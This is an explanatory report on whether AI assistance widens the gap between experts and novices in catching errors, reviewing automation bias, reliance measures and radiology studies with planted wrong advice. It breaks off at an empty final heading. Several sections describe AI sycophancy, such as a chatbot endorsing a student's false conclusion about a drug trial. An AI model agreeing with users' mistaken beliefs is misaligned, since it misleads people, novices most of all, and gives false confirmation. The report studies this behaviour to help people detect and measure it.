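# Does AI assistance widen the gap between experts and novices in detecting errors?

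## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Researchers disagree about whether AI assistance widens the gap in error detection between experts, who know a field well, and novices, who are new to it. Error detection means noticing that an answer is wrong and rejecting it, whether the assistant gave the answer or the person reached it alone.

Suppose a statistician and a first-year biology student each read about a small drug trial that found no significant difference between the drug and a placebo. Each tells a chatbot that the drug therefore does not work, and the chatbot agrees and adds a fluent paragraph of reasons. The statistician, who wrote in haste, pauses at one of the reasons, remembers that a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and drops the idea. The student takes the paragraph as confirmation and puts the conclusion into an essay.

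The claim is that experts catch an AI assistant's errors that novices miss, and that an assistant that agrees with its user widens this gap. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) argues for both parts. It describes a software architect who corrects flawed AI-written code within seconds and a novice developer who deploys the same code. According to the paper, the assistant's tendency to agree then has a "multiplicative effect" on the gap, because experts use each round of feedback to improve the work while novices steer it towards "increasingly confident mediocrity". The evidence is thin, consisting of informal observations of some 10 to 20 colleagues at one software company who were not all doing the same tasks, and the paper offers it only as a source of hypotheses.

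Punya Mishra, who writes about AI in education, similarly argues in the blog post *The Yes-Bot Problem* that agreeable chatbots widen learning gaps, because students who already grasp the core concepts can resist them while other students can't tell when they are being misled. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) also argues that agreeable chatbots mislead novices in particular.

The claim seems plausible because a person can reject a wrong answer only if they know something that conflicts with it or can work it out. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort that learners must supply to tell usable AI output from unusable output before they learn from it. The burden is heaviest for weaker students, who have less of the prior knowledge that checking requires and often less time and confidence. Stein argues in *When the Machine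 Is Usually Right*, an essay that credits three AI tools as co-writers, that experts keep the skills they need to detect a machine's errors even when they trust it too much. An AI's agreement also feels like evidence to users, though it provides none. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) concludes that agreeable AI makes users more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth. Novices hold more false beliefs about a subject than experts do, so an agreeable assistant has more of them to confirm.

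One weakness in the argument is that an expert who is wrong gets the same false confirmation as a novice, and may be less inclined to question it. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills cite earlier work in which experts seemed to use a decision aid to confirm their own hypotheses, while novices took it as a guide. They also give a milder version of the first part of the claim, that both groups rely too much on automated advice but novices do so more. This version is more credible than the blunt one, and it makes the question one of degree.

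### The prediction of levelling

The rival prediction is that AI levels performance by supplying what novices lack. The economist David Autor suggested in 2024 that generative AI could let people with limited formal training do work that once required long education. Another economist, Daron Acemoglu, cautioned the same year that the effects might be more modest and less evenly spread. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, set out both positions and explain how levelling would work. Formal education develops abstract reasoning and practice in complex writing. An assistant that formulates and drafts makes up for a lack of these, so people with less education gain more from it. Cruces and colleagues add that users must still evaluate and select what the assistant produces, a task that includes detecting errors.

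There are two proposals for reconciling the predictions. An holds that AI levels performance on routine, well-structured tasks and widens differences on complex ones that call for judgement. Dang and Nguyen hold that the effect depends on who checks the AI's output. Strong users gain most if users must screen it themselves, and weak users gain most if someone competent has screened it beforehand. These proposals often agree in practice, but they differ when a task is difficult and an expert has already verified the output. In that case, An's account implies a wider gap, and Dang and Nguyen's implies a narrower one.

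The two predictions can also both be true of the same people, since one concerns overall performance and the other concerns the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Working alone, an expert gets 85 right and a novice 55. With the assistant, the novice accepts every answer and gets 90 right, while the expert accepts all the right answers, corrects half of the wrong ones and gets 95. The gap shrinks from 30 questions to 5. On the 10 questions the assistant got wrong, the expert would have answered 8 correctly alone and the novice 5. With the assistant, the expert gets 5 of them right and the novice none, so the gap grows from 3 to 5 and both do worse than they would have alone.

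### Who counts as an expert

A novice has little knowledge or practice in the task at hand, whatever their skill elsewhere, and an expert has a lot. A surgeon who asks a chatbot about tax law is a novice. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise more strictly, as knowledge of a specific domain that a person acquires through experience or training and that leads to superior, reproducible performance. They require performance because a person can reason well by the standards of a field and still be wrong, as when an astrologer reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour without predicting anything accurately.

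Many researchers classify people as experts by years of experience, credentials such as degrees and job titles, or self-rated knowledge, without measuring performance. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, studies in that field tend to count medical students as novices, doctors in specialist training as intermediates and senior physicians as experts. A large meta-analysis of eye-tracking research included eight radiology studies, six of which defined experts by rank, years of experience or both. Yet a senior radiologist with broad knowledge is not necessarily the best at spotting an abnormality on a scan, and skill with one type of image may not carry over to another.

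These measures can disagree with one another. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 professionals from medicine, ecology and other life sciences, in six workshops, to rate how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their own area. People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94. Colleagues' ratings also rose with years of experience in all six workshops, but with publications and with qualifications in only two each. Colleagues' ratings did not significantly predict who answered accurately in any workshop. The groups were small, with 13 to 25 people and 5 to 10 questions each, so the study could have missed a modest link, but probably not a strong one.

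*Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* tested how well people judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Accuracy was associated with formal qualifications and confidence in one's own diagnoses, but not with years of work experience. Qualifications and confidence were thus useful guides to accuracy in this study, unlike standing among colleagues in Burgman's workshops. A finding about "experts" therefore depends on how the researchers chose them, and comparing two studies may mean comparing people with long service in one to people with high test scores in the other.

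Skill with AI tools is a further complication. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats the ability to interact effectively with AI as separate from academic record and prior knowledge of the subject. An, however, argues that domain knowledge, rather than skill in writing prompts, determines what people get out of an assistant. If An is wrong, a novice who is good with chatbots might catch errors that an expert new to chatbots would miss.

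Researchers also know a good deal about how novices respond to an AI assistant's mistakes, but much less about how experts do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite available evidence against it, or to miss problems the system does not flag. The term long predates chatbots and comes from research on cockpits and other control rooms. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that can result. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. They make an omission error when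 they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, a lawyer makes a commission error by citing a case that a chatbot invented, and an omission error by overlooking a missing clause in a contract because the chatbot's review did not mention it.

Omission errors are easier to forget, perhaps because nothing visible goes wrong. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. That description fits commission errors better, because when a system misses a problem, there is often no output to rely on. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports automation bias in both naive and expert participants.

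Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is a feeling. A hurried programmer may paste in an assistant's code despite distrusting it. Earlier automation researchers called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. A person can avoid over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance by accepting all of it, but either policy leads to the other failure. The claim therefore depends on discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Researchers usually estimate this ability by comparing people's answers before and after the advice.

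In the invented example, the person starts out wrong, the assistant gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Methods of measuring over-reliance differ on how to score this situation. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional method that counts it as over-reliance. A newer method, from 2023, excludes it because a person who already agreed with the advice gives no evidence of whether the advice influenced them. Excluding it makes sense if the assistant ignores its user's opinion, but if the assistant tends to repeat that opinion, the method leaves out the cases in which agreement does harm.

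### Three kinds of error detection

People use the phrase "catching errors" for three different tasks, and expertise may matter differently in each.

The first is finding errors in the AI's output. The assistant proposes a diagnosis or a piece of code, and the person has to find what is wrong with it. The claim that experts have the advantage is based on this task, because the person must use their own knowledge to catch an error the assistant made.

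The roles are reversed when people use AI to find their own errors. The assistant points out a mistake, and the person has to accept the correction. Novices stand to gain more here because they make more mistakes, and much of the argument that AI narrows the gap depends on this. Expertise can even be a disadvantage if an expert is too sure of a first answer to give it up. An assistant that agrees with its user does the most harm in this task because it doesn't point out the mistakes it was supposed to catch.

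Editors, auditors and peer reviewers look for errors in other people's work. *Don't overthink it*, for example, compares how experts and novices look for errors in business process models, the diagrams firms use to describe their procedures. An assistant can help with such work, but the reviewer then has to question both the document and the assistant's comments on it. False alarms also count, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every error without showing which parts are actually wrong. Someone who is good at reviewing other people's work may not be good at questioning an assistant, particularly when its text is fluent and the reviewer has asked for its help.

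### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with what its user believes or wants, whether or not that is correct. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition comes from Sharma and colleagues, who describe language models that favour answers matching the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Researchers suspect that training on human approval is one cause.

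Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, give a more exact test, which requires three things. The user must have given a cue, such as a stated belief or a leading question. The reply must move towards that cue. And the move must compromise what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or dropping a needed caveat. The chatbot's reply to the biology student meets all three conditions. A polite tone does not count as sycophancy on this test, nor does changing an answer in response to new evidence.

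Under this definition, a sycophantic reply can be correct. An assistant that endorses an expert's correct opinion without examining it may be sycophantic, although it will look accurate to the expert. An observer therefore learns very little from one agreeable answer to a correct user, but can detect sycophancy by giving the same assistant both right and wrong opinions and comparing the replies.

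Some researchers criticise the term "sycophancy". A sycophant in the ordinary sense flatters someone to gain an advantage, and *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects that language models have no interests to advance and proposes "complacent" instead. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found no systematic definition in AI research and five different ways of measuring the behaviour, from giving the model a description of its user to asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the replies struck them as sycophantic. "Sycophancy" remains the usual term, and this report uses it without implying anything about motives.

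### Open-ended inquiry

Judging whether someone over-relies or under-relies on advice requires knowing which advice was wrong. In open-ended inquiry, such as research, the question may shift along the way and there is no answer key. A biologist who asks an assistant whether an odd measurement deserves a month of follow-up work cannot look up the answer, and neither can anyone who wants to score the biologist's decision. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect when there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Li and colleagues see a similar difficulty with sycophancy, since a reply in an advisory conversation can seem entirely appropriate while leaving a bad assumption unchallenged.

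Expertise is also less certain in such work. Larrick and Feiler hold that experience produces real experts only where the task is predictable and people get prompt, accurate feedback on their judgements. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea was sound, and may never learn this about ideas they dropped on an assistant's advice.

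## How can a gap in error detection be measured?

When the correct answers are known, researchers can measure the gap by giving experts and novices the same cases and the same advice, some of it wrong. The result depends heavily on which cases they count. In the same set of answers, the gap can narrow overall but widen on the cases where the assistant is wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 questions.

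### Answers before and after advice

In the usual procedure, a person judges a case alone, sees the assistant's advice and then gives a final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduces two measures based on this procedure.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, since these do not show whether it had any influence. From the other four they calculate two rates:

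- Acceptance of right advice, which they call relative AI reliance (RAIR), covers the cases in which the person starts wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Resistance to wrong advice, which they call relative self-reliance (RSR), covers the cases in which the person starts right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

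If someone starts out wrong on 10 cases, gets correct advice on all of them and switches to the advised answer on 6, their acceptance rate is 60%. Someone who judged advice perfectly would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer in this way. Four showed the advice from the outset, so at least two did both. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, so studies that ask for a first answer may overstate how well people resist wrong advice in everyday use, when they may ask a chatbot before forming an answer of their own.

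Neither rate measures whether the person noticed an error, because someone can reject a wrong answer out of general distrust, or suspect it and follow it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all of the 18 studies it reviews measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism.

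### How a gap can narrow and widen at once

Four quantities are enough to work out how accurate a person will be with an assistant. Let *u* be unaided accuracy, *a* the AI's accuracy, *R* acceptance of right advice and *S* resistance to wrong advice. If people keep their answer whenever the assistant agrees with it, then:

assisted accuracy = *a*[*u* + (1 − *u*)*R*] + (1 − *a*)*uS*

The first part of the formula covers cases where the AI is right, in which people end up right if they started right or if they started wrong and switched. The second part covers cases where the AI is wrong, in which people end up right only if they started right and kept their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in different notation.

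In an invented example, a novice is right half the time alone, accepts 80% of right advice and resists 30% of wrong advice (*u* = 0.5, *R* = 0.8, *S* = 0.3). An expert is right 80% of the time alone, accepts 40% of right advice and resists 80% of wrong advice (*u* = 0.8, *R* = 0.4, *S* = 0.8). The assistant is right 90% of the time.

| | Novice | Expert | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
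| With the assistant, AI-right cases | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| With the assistant, AI-wrong cases | 15% | 64% | 49 points |
| With the assistant, all cases | 82.5% | 85.6% | 3.1 points |

Overall, the assistant nearly closes the gap between experts and novices. In cases where the AI is wrong, the gap grows from 30 points to 49, but these cases are only a tenth of the total, so they have little effect on the overall figure.

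With these numbers, the overall gap grows beyond its original 30 points only if the AI is right less than about 37% of the time, and few people would keep using such an assistant. If the AI is right more than about 96% of the time, the novice overtakes the expert. Even if the expert accepted right advice as readily as the novice does, the AI would have to be right less than about 44% of the time for the overall gap to widen.

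The gap on cases where the AI is wrong does not have to widen either, because experts start with more right answers and so have more to lose. If the expert resisted only 30% of wrong advice, as the novice does, the expert would get 24% right and the novice 15%, a gap of 9 points. For the gap to grow beyond 30 points, the expert has to resist more than 56% of wrong advice. The gap therefore widens only if experts are better than novices at resisting wrong advice by enough to make up for the additional right answers they could lose.

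The example also treats the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong as equally difficult for people, which is often untrue. Berger and colleagues reanalysed 10 datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, deepfake videos and the truth of news headlines. They looked at cases where one person disagreed with the AI, and checked what a second person had answered without seeing the AI's advice. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. People and AI therefore tend to get the same cases wrong, so a careful study measures people's unaided accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. The formula also needs changing for a sycophantic assistant, whose accuracy depends on what its user already believes.

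### Discrimination and readiness to follow

The invented expert rejects more wrong advice than the novice, but also rejects more right advice, so some of the expert's resistance may come from a general reluctance to take advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates this reluctance from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI.

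In this theory, each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less believable. Right advice seems more believable on average, but some wrong advice seems more believable than some right advice. The person follows any advice whose believability passes a threshold. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the average believability of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. Response bias, written *c*, gives the position of the threshold. A negative *c* means the person tends to follow advice whatever its quality, and a positive *c* means the person tends to reject it.

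Both numbers are calculated from the hit rate, which is how often the person follows right advice (*R*), and the false-alarm rate, which is how often the person follows wrong advice (1 − *S*). If right and wrong advice vary equally in believability, then *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) and *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)], where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The novice in the example has a *d′* of 0.32 and a *c* of −0.68. The expert has a *d′* of 0.59 and a *c* of 0.55, so the expert is better at telling right advice from wrong but also far more reluctant to follow advice.

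A person can do better on AI-wrong cases just by trusting the AI less. If the novice becomes as reluctant as the expert to accept advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong, the novice will accept about 35% of right advice and 24% of wrong advice. Accuracy on AI-wrong cases then rises from 15% to 38%, while overall accuracy falls from 82.5% to 64.5%. Researchers who looked only at the AI-wrong cases would mistake the novice's reluctance for a large gain in error detection.

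Trusting too little is also the expert's main problem in the example. Rejecting right advice lowers the expert's overall accuracy by 10.8 points, while accepting wrong advice lowers it by only 1.6. Both the expert and the novice would have improved their scores to 90% by adopting every answer the assistant gave.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Under this definition, the same results can suggest both under-reliance, because a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, and over-reliance, because most of the loss comes from wrong advice that the person accepted. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into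 a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from following it on the wrong cases. Their method also accounts for the stakes, so choosing badly between two almost equally reliable answers adds little to the measured loss.

Participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets behaved much like the invented expert. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. For five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues also divided participants into high, middle and low performers by unaided accuracy, and found no systematic difference in *d′* or *c* between the high and low groups. This is evidence against the idea that people who are good at a task are also good at screening advice about it, but it is limited because the comparison was between people in the same study, such as stronger and weaker dermatologists, and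 not between dermatologists and lay people.

A person can have a high *d′* without finding a flaw in the advice. In a task with two possible answers, if a person and an AI disagree, one of them must be right, so judging the advice means judging one's own first answer. People who feel unsure when they are wrong will score well without examining the advice.

### A stress test for users

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes giving people bad AI advice and measuring how well they still perform, much as engineers apply a known strain to a structure and measure how much function survives. For isolated errors, Liu compares people's accuracy before and after they see the advice in cases where the AI is wrong. For a lasting decline in the AI's quality, Liu tracks performance over time as a share of its earlier level.

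Liu applied the framework to public data from five studies with 1,074 participants. Two of the studies used the same format on different groups. In one, 244 non-experts made 24 judgements about art. In the other, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made 24 judgements in their field. In both studies, the advice was wrong on five of the 24 cases.

| | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professionals |
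|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AI-wrong cases before advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy on AI-wrong cases after advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change | −17.2 points | −7.1 points |
| Acceptance of right advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |

The formula, unaided accuracy multiplied by resistance, predicts 34.1% for the art group and 43.4% for the dermatologists, both within a percentage point of the observed figures.

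The dermatologists seem to have resisted wrong advice much better, but mainly because they rarely changed their minds. They switched to right advice in 10% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and to wrong advice in about 15% of the cases where it would have misled them. The corresponding figures for non-experts were 31% and 33%. On these averages, neither group showed any ability to tell right advice from wrong. The five cases where the AI was wrong may have been unusually hard, which would have made people less sure of their right answers and quicker to abandon them. Even so, the dermatologists' smaller loss is poor evidence that expertise helps people recognise bad advice.

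In the art study, people who did better on the cases where the AI was wrong tended to do worse on the 19 cases where it was right, with a correlation of −0.42. We would expect this if people differ mainly in how readily they follow advice. The link was weaker among the dermatologists. Liu therefore recommends reporting results for right and wrong advice together, so that nobody mistakes a refusal to use the AI for resilience.

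The test of a lasting decline used chess. One group chose moves over 30 trials with help from an AI whose accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth. People's final choices were good 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. They therefore kept 30% and then 47% of their earlier performance, or 38.5% on average. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable decline. People thus adapted to the bad advice, but only partly and after their performance had fallen sharply.

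Another of the five studies had 249 people solve logic problems, some of them after a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial reduced the average misjudgement by about a third. It did not improve accuracy on problems the AI got wrong, so people can learn to judge their own ability more accurately without catching more of an assistant's mistakes.

### Interfaces that make people follow more

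A study of used-car prices shows how being more willing to follow advice can be mistaken for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave them an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications. Half of the participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. Half of each group also received written explanations.

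Average accuracy was 61.8% with the plain verdict and 66.9% with both additions. With both additions, people followed right advice 77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%, and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time instead of 43.8%. The signal detection measure *d′* barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.38, while *c* moved from −0.31 to −0.56. Accuracy rose because people more often followed an AI that was usually right. The additions did not detectably help them tell right advice from wrong, though a study of this size could have missed a small improvement.

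Participants found the AI's advice especially persuasive when the two separate conclusions agreed. Seeing conclusions that agreed made them follow correct advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and override wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Seeing conclusions that conflicted changed almost nothing. Agreement didn't indicate whether the AI was right in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed.

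People who scored higher on a questionnaire about their knowledge of cars were more likely to override wrong advice. This fits the claim that experts catch more errors, but without knowing how often they also overrode correct advice, we can't tell whether they were better at spotting errors or just more likely to override any advice.

### Problems of design

The car study excluded professional dealers and appraisers to avoid a ceiling effect, a common problem in comparing experts with novices. A ceiling effect occurs when people do so well alone that they have almost no room to improve, and it makes assistance appear to narrow the gap. An expert who is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from perfect advice, while a novice who is right 50% of the time can gain 50. Excluding the experts avoids this problem, but the study then can't show how assistance affects them. Using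 harder cases would leave both groups room to improve.

The car study also had no unaided group and did not ask for a first answer. A participant who agreed with a wrong verdict may have been misled by it, or may have misjudged the price independently. In Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning study with 258 participants, accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six versions of the task. Most of that difference existed before the advice, which lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, so the range is poor evidence that some versions made people far more vulnerable to bad advice. Similarly, a novice's low score on cases where the AI was wrong may show only that the novice found those cases hard.

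Researchers often plant far more errors than people would meet in ordinary use. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 86% accuracy, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on 8 of the 16 that each participant saw. The mix of cases changes the overall result even if nobody's behaviour changes. The invented expert leads the novice by 3 points when the AI is right 90% of the time, and by 23.5 points when it is right half the time. People who keep meeting errors may also become more watchful, as the chess players seem to have done. Realistic error rates, however, can leave too few errors to study. If an AI were right 99% of the time, only about one participant in five would meet an error in 24 cases. The mammography experiment in the next section also relies on planted errors, so the same caution applies to its results.

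A study can contain thousands of judgements but include very few experts. Two of Berger and colleagues' datasets, on detecting lesions during colonoscopy, contain more than 10,000 judgements between them, but from only 10 experts and 11 non-experts. One or two unusual doctors could shift the average of either group. Measures for individuals can be even less reliable. In Liu's art and dermatology data, people were initially right on about half of the five cases where the AI was wrong, so each person's resistance score is based on two or three decisions.

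When researchers use a short test to sort people into strong and weak performers, some people land in the weak group through bad luck and would score higher the next time even without help. If everyone then gets an AI assistant, that improvement will look like a benefit of AI. Researchers can guard against this by using a separate test to sort people, or by including a group that repeats the task unaided.

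Comparing experts on one task with novices on another is riskier than any of these. Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' scores by 10 points less than the art group's, but Liu calls this difference purely descriptive because both the task and the people differed. Wrong advice about a skin lesion may be less persuasive than wrong advice about a painting, whoever receives it. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give dermatologists and lay people the same skin images and the same wrong advice.

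## Do experts catch more of a machine's errors than novices do?

In most experiments that gave experienced and inexperienced people the same wrong advice, the experienced people got more answers right. They may have recognised the errors, but they may also have already known more of the answers or followed advice less often in general. Most of these experiments come from medicine, especially radiology, where researchers can show the same images to people at different stages of training.

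### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that describes what the image shows and helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

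| Radiologists | Accuracy, AI-right cases | Accuracy, AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups of radiologists were within three points of each other. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got five or six of the 12 cases right on average, and the inexperienced ones got two or three. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, but they were still wrong on more than half of these cases.

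RSNA describes this group's accuracy as falling from 82% to 45.5%, but the two figures come from different mammograms, and nobody read either set without the AI. The 12 cases the AI got wrong may have been harder, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong advice lowered anyone's accuracy.

The study also can't show that experts were better at resisting wrong advice. Suppose that, working alone, the inexperienced radiologists would have got 33% of the 12 cases right and the very experienced ones 76%. If both groups had then kept 60% of their right answers, they would have ended up with about 20% and 46%, almost exactly the observed results. The groups' similar scores on cases where the AI was right don't rule out this explanation, because right suggestions could have raised the weaker readers' scores to match those of the stronger ones.

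A second measure gives better evidence that the advice itself affected the groups differently. Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly readers leaned towards the AI's suggestion when it was wrongly high. The average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers were also less confident in their ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. They may have followed the AI because they doubted themselves, whether or not its suggestion looked right. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments like this one as grounds for a hypothesis, not as established.

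### Studies with a better baseline

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. Three were trainees with 6 to 12 months in neuroradiology, three were certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there.

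Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Without the AI, the three groups gave the falsely marked places a 1 about equally often, in 19, 18 and 19 of 30 ratings. With the AI, the trainees' count fell to 7, the certified radiologists' fell to 14, and the neuroradiologists' stayed at 19. The change among certified radiologists was not statistically significant. Trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these places 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 times without it.

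The groups were equally accurate without AI, so unaided accuracy can't explain why their results differed with it. But the neuroradiologists had already found 94% of the real aneurysms on their own, which left very few for the AI to help them find. They may have distinguished the AI's correct marks from its wrong ones, or they may have ignored the software. With only three readers in each group, one unusual reader could also have shifted the result.

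*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Participants judged whether X-rays of the arm or hand showed an abnormality, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and confidence level. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

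On examinations the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. On examinations the AI got right, both groups improved by similar amounts, so the qualified radiographers were not just ignoring the AI. Students said the AI's verdict had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not. The before and after figures are also hard to compare because participants gave their first answers about single images and their last about whole examinations.

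The largest study gives the least support for a widening gap. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. Participants diagnosed each ear as normal, infected or containing fluid without an acute infection. They then diagnosed the photographs again with suggestions from an invented AI, which was wrong on three of them. On those three, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work. The experienced doctors led the students by 21 percentage points before the advice and 19 after it.

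Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 20 points. They base this conclusion on a different figure, the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice for each one they kept. This ratio was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, so students resisted about 42% of wrong advice and the doctors about 53%. By the formula in the previous section, the doctors would have had to resist about 64% for their lead to grow.

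The same data are still some of the best evidence that experience helps people tell right advice from wrong. The corresponding figures for right advice imply that students accepted about 48% of it and the most experienced doctors about 60%. The doctors therefore accepted more right advice and less wrong advice, which a general reluctance to take advice can't explain. Students were more likely to switch from a right answer to wrong advice than from a wrong answer to right advice. The evidence is limited because it depends on only three photographs that the AI got wrong. Those photographs were also harder than the rest, with an unaided accuracy of 41% against 67%.

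Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, controlled for case difficulty by making two versions of each case, one with a correct estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. They used ChatGPT to write the 15 fictional breast imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and edited. Twenty radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) each saw one version of every case. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging placement.

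The residents had to choose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Early-stage residents chose correctly 77.3% of the time with right estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The two groups differed most in the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate made the risk look too low. In those cases, early-stage residents chose correctly 92% of the time with right estimates and 48% with wrong ones, while advanced residents did at least as well with wrong estimates as with right ones.

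No resident worked without an estimate, so some of the early-stage residents' 32-point difference may reflect help from right estimates rather than harm from wrong ones. The residents' ratings of their trust in the estimates are more revealing, because they are close to a direct measure of noticing an error. On a scale from 1 to 5, advanced residents gave right estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a 1, while early-stage residents gave them a 4 and a 3. The advanced residents were clearly better at noticing errors. But the errors were large, with wrong estimates at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, and both groups might have missed smaller errors.

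### Evidence from outside medicine

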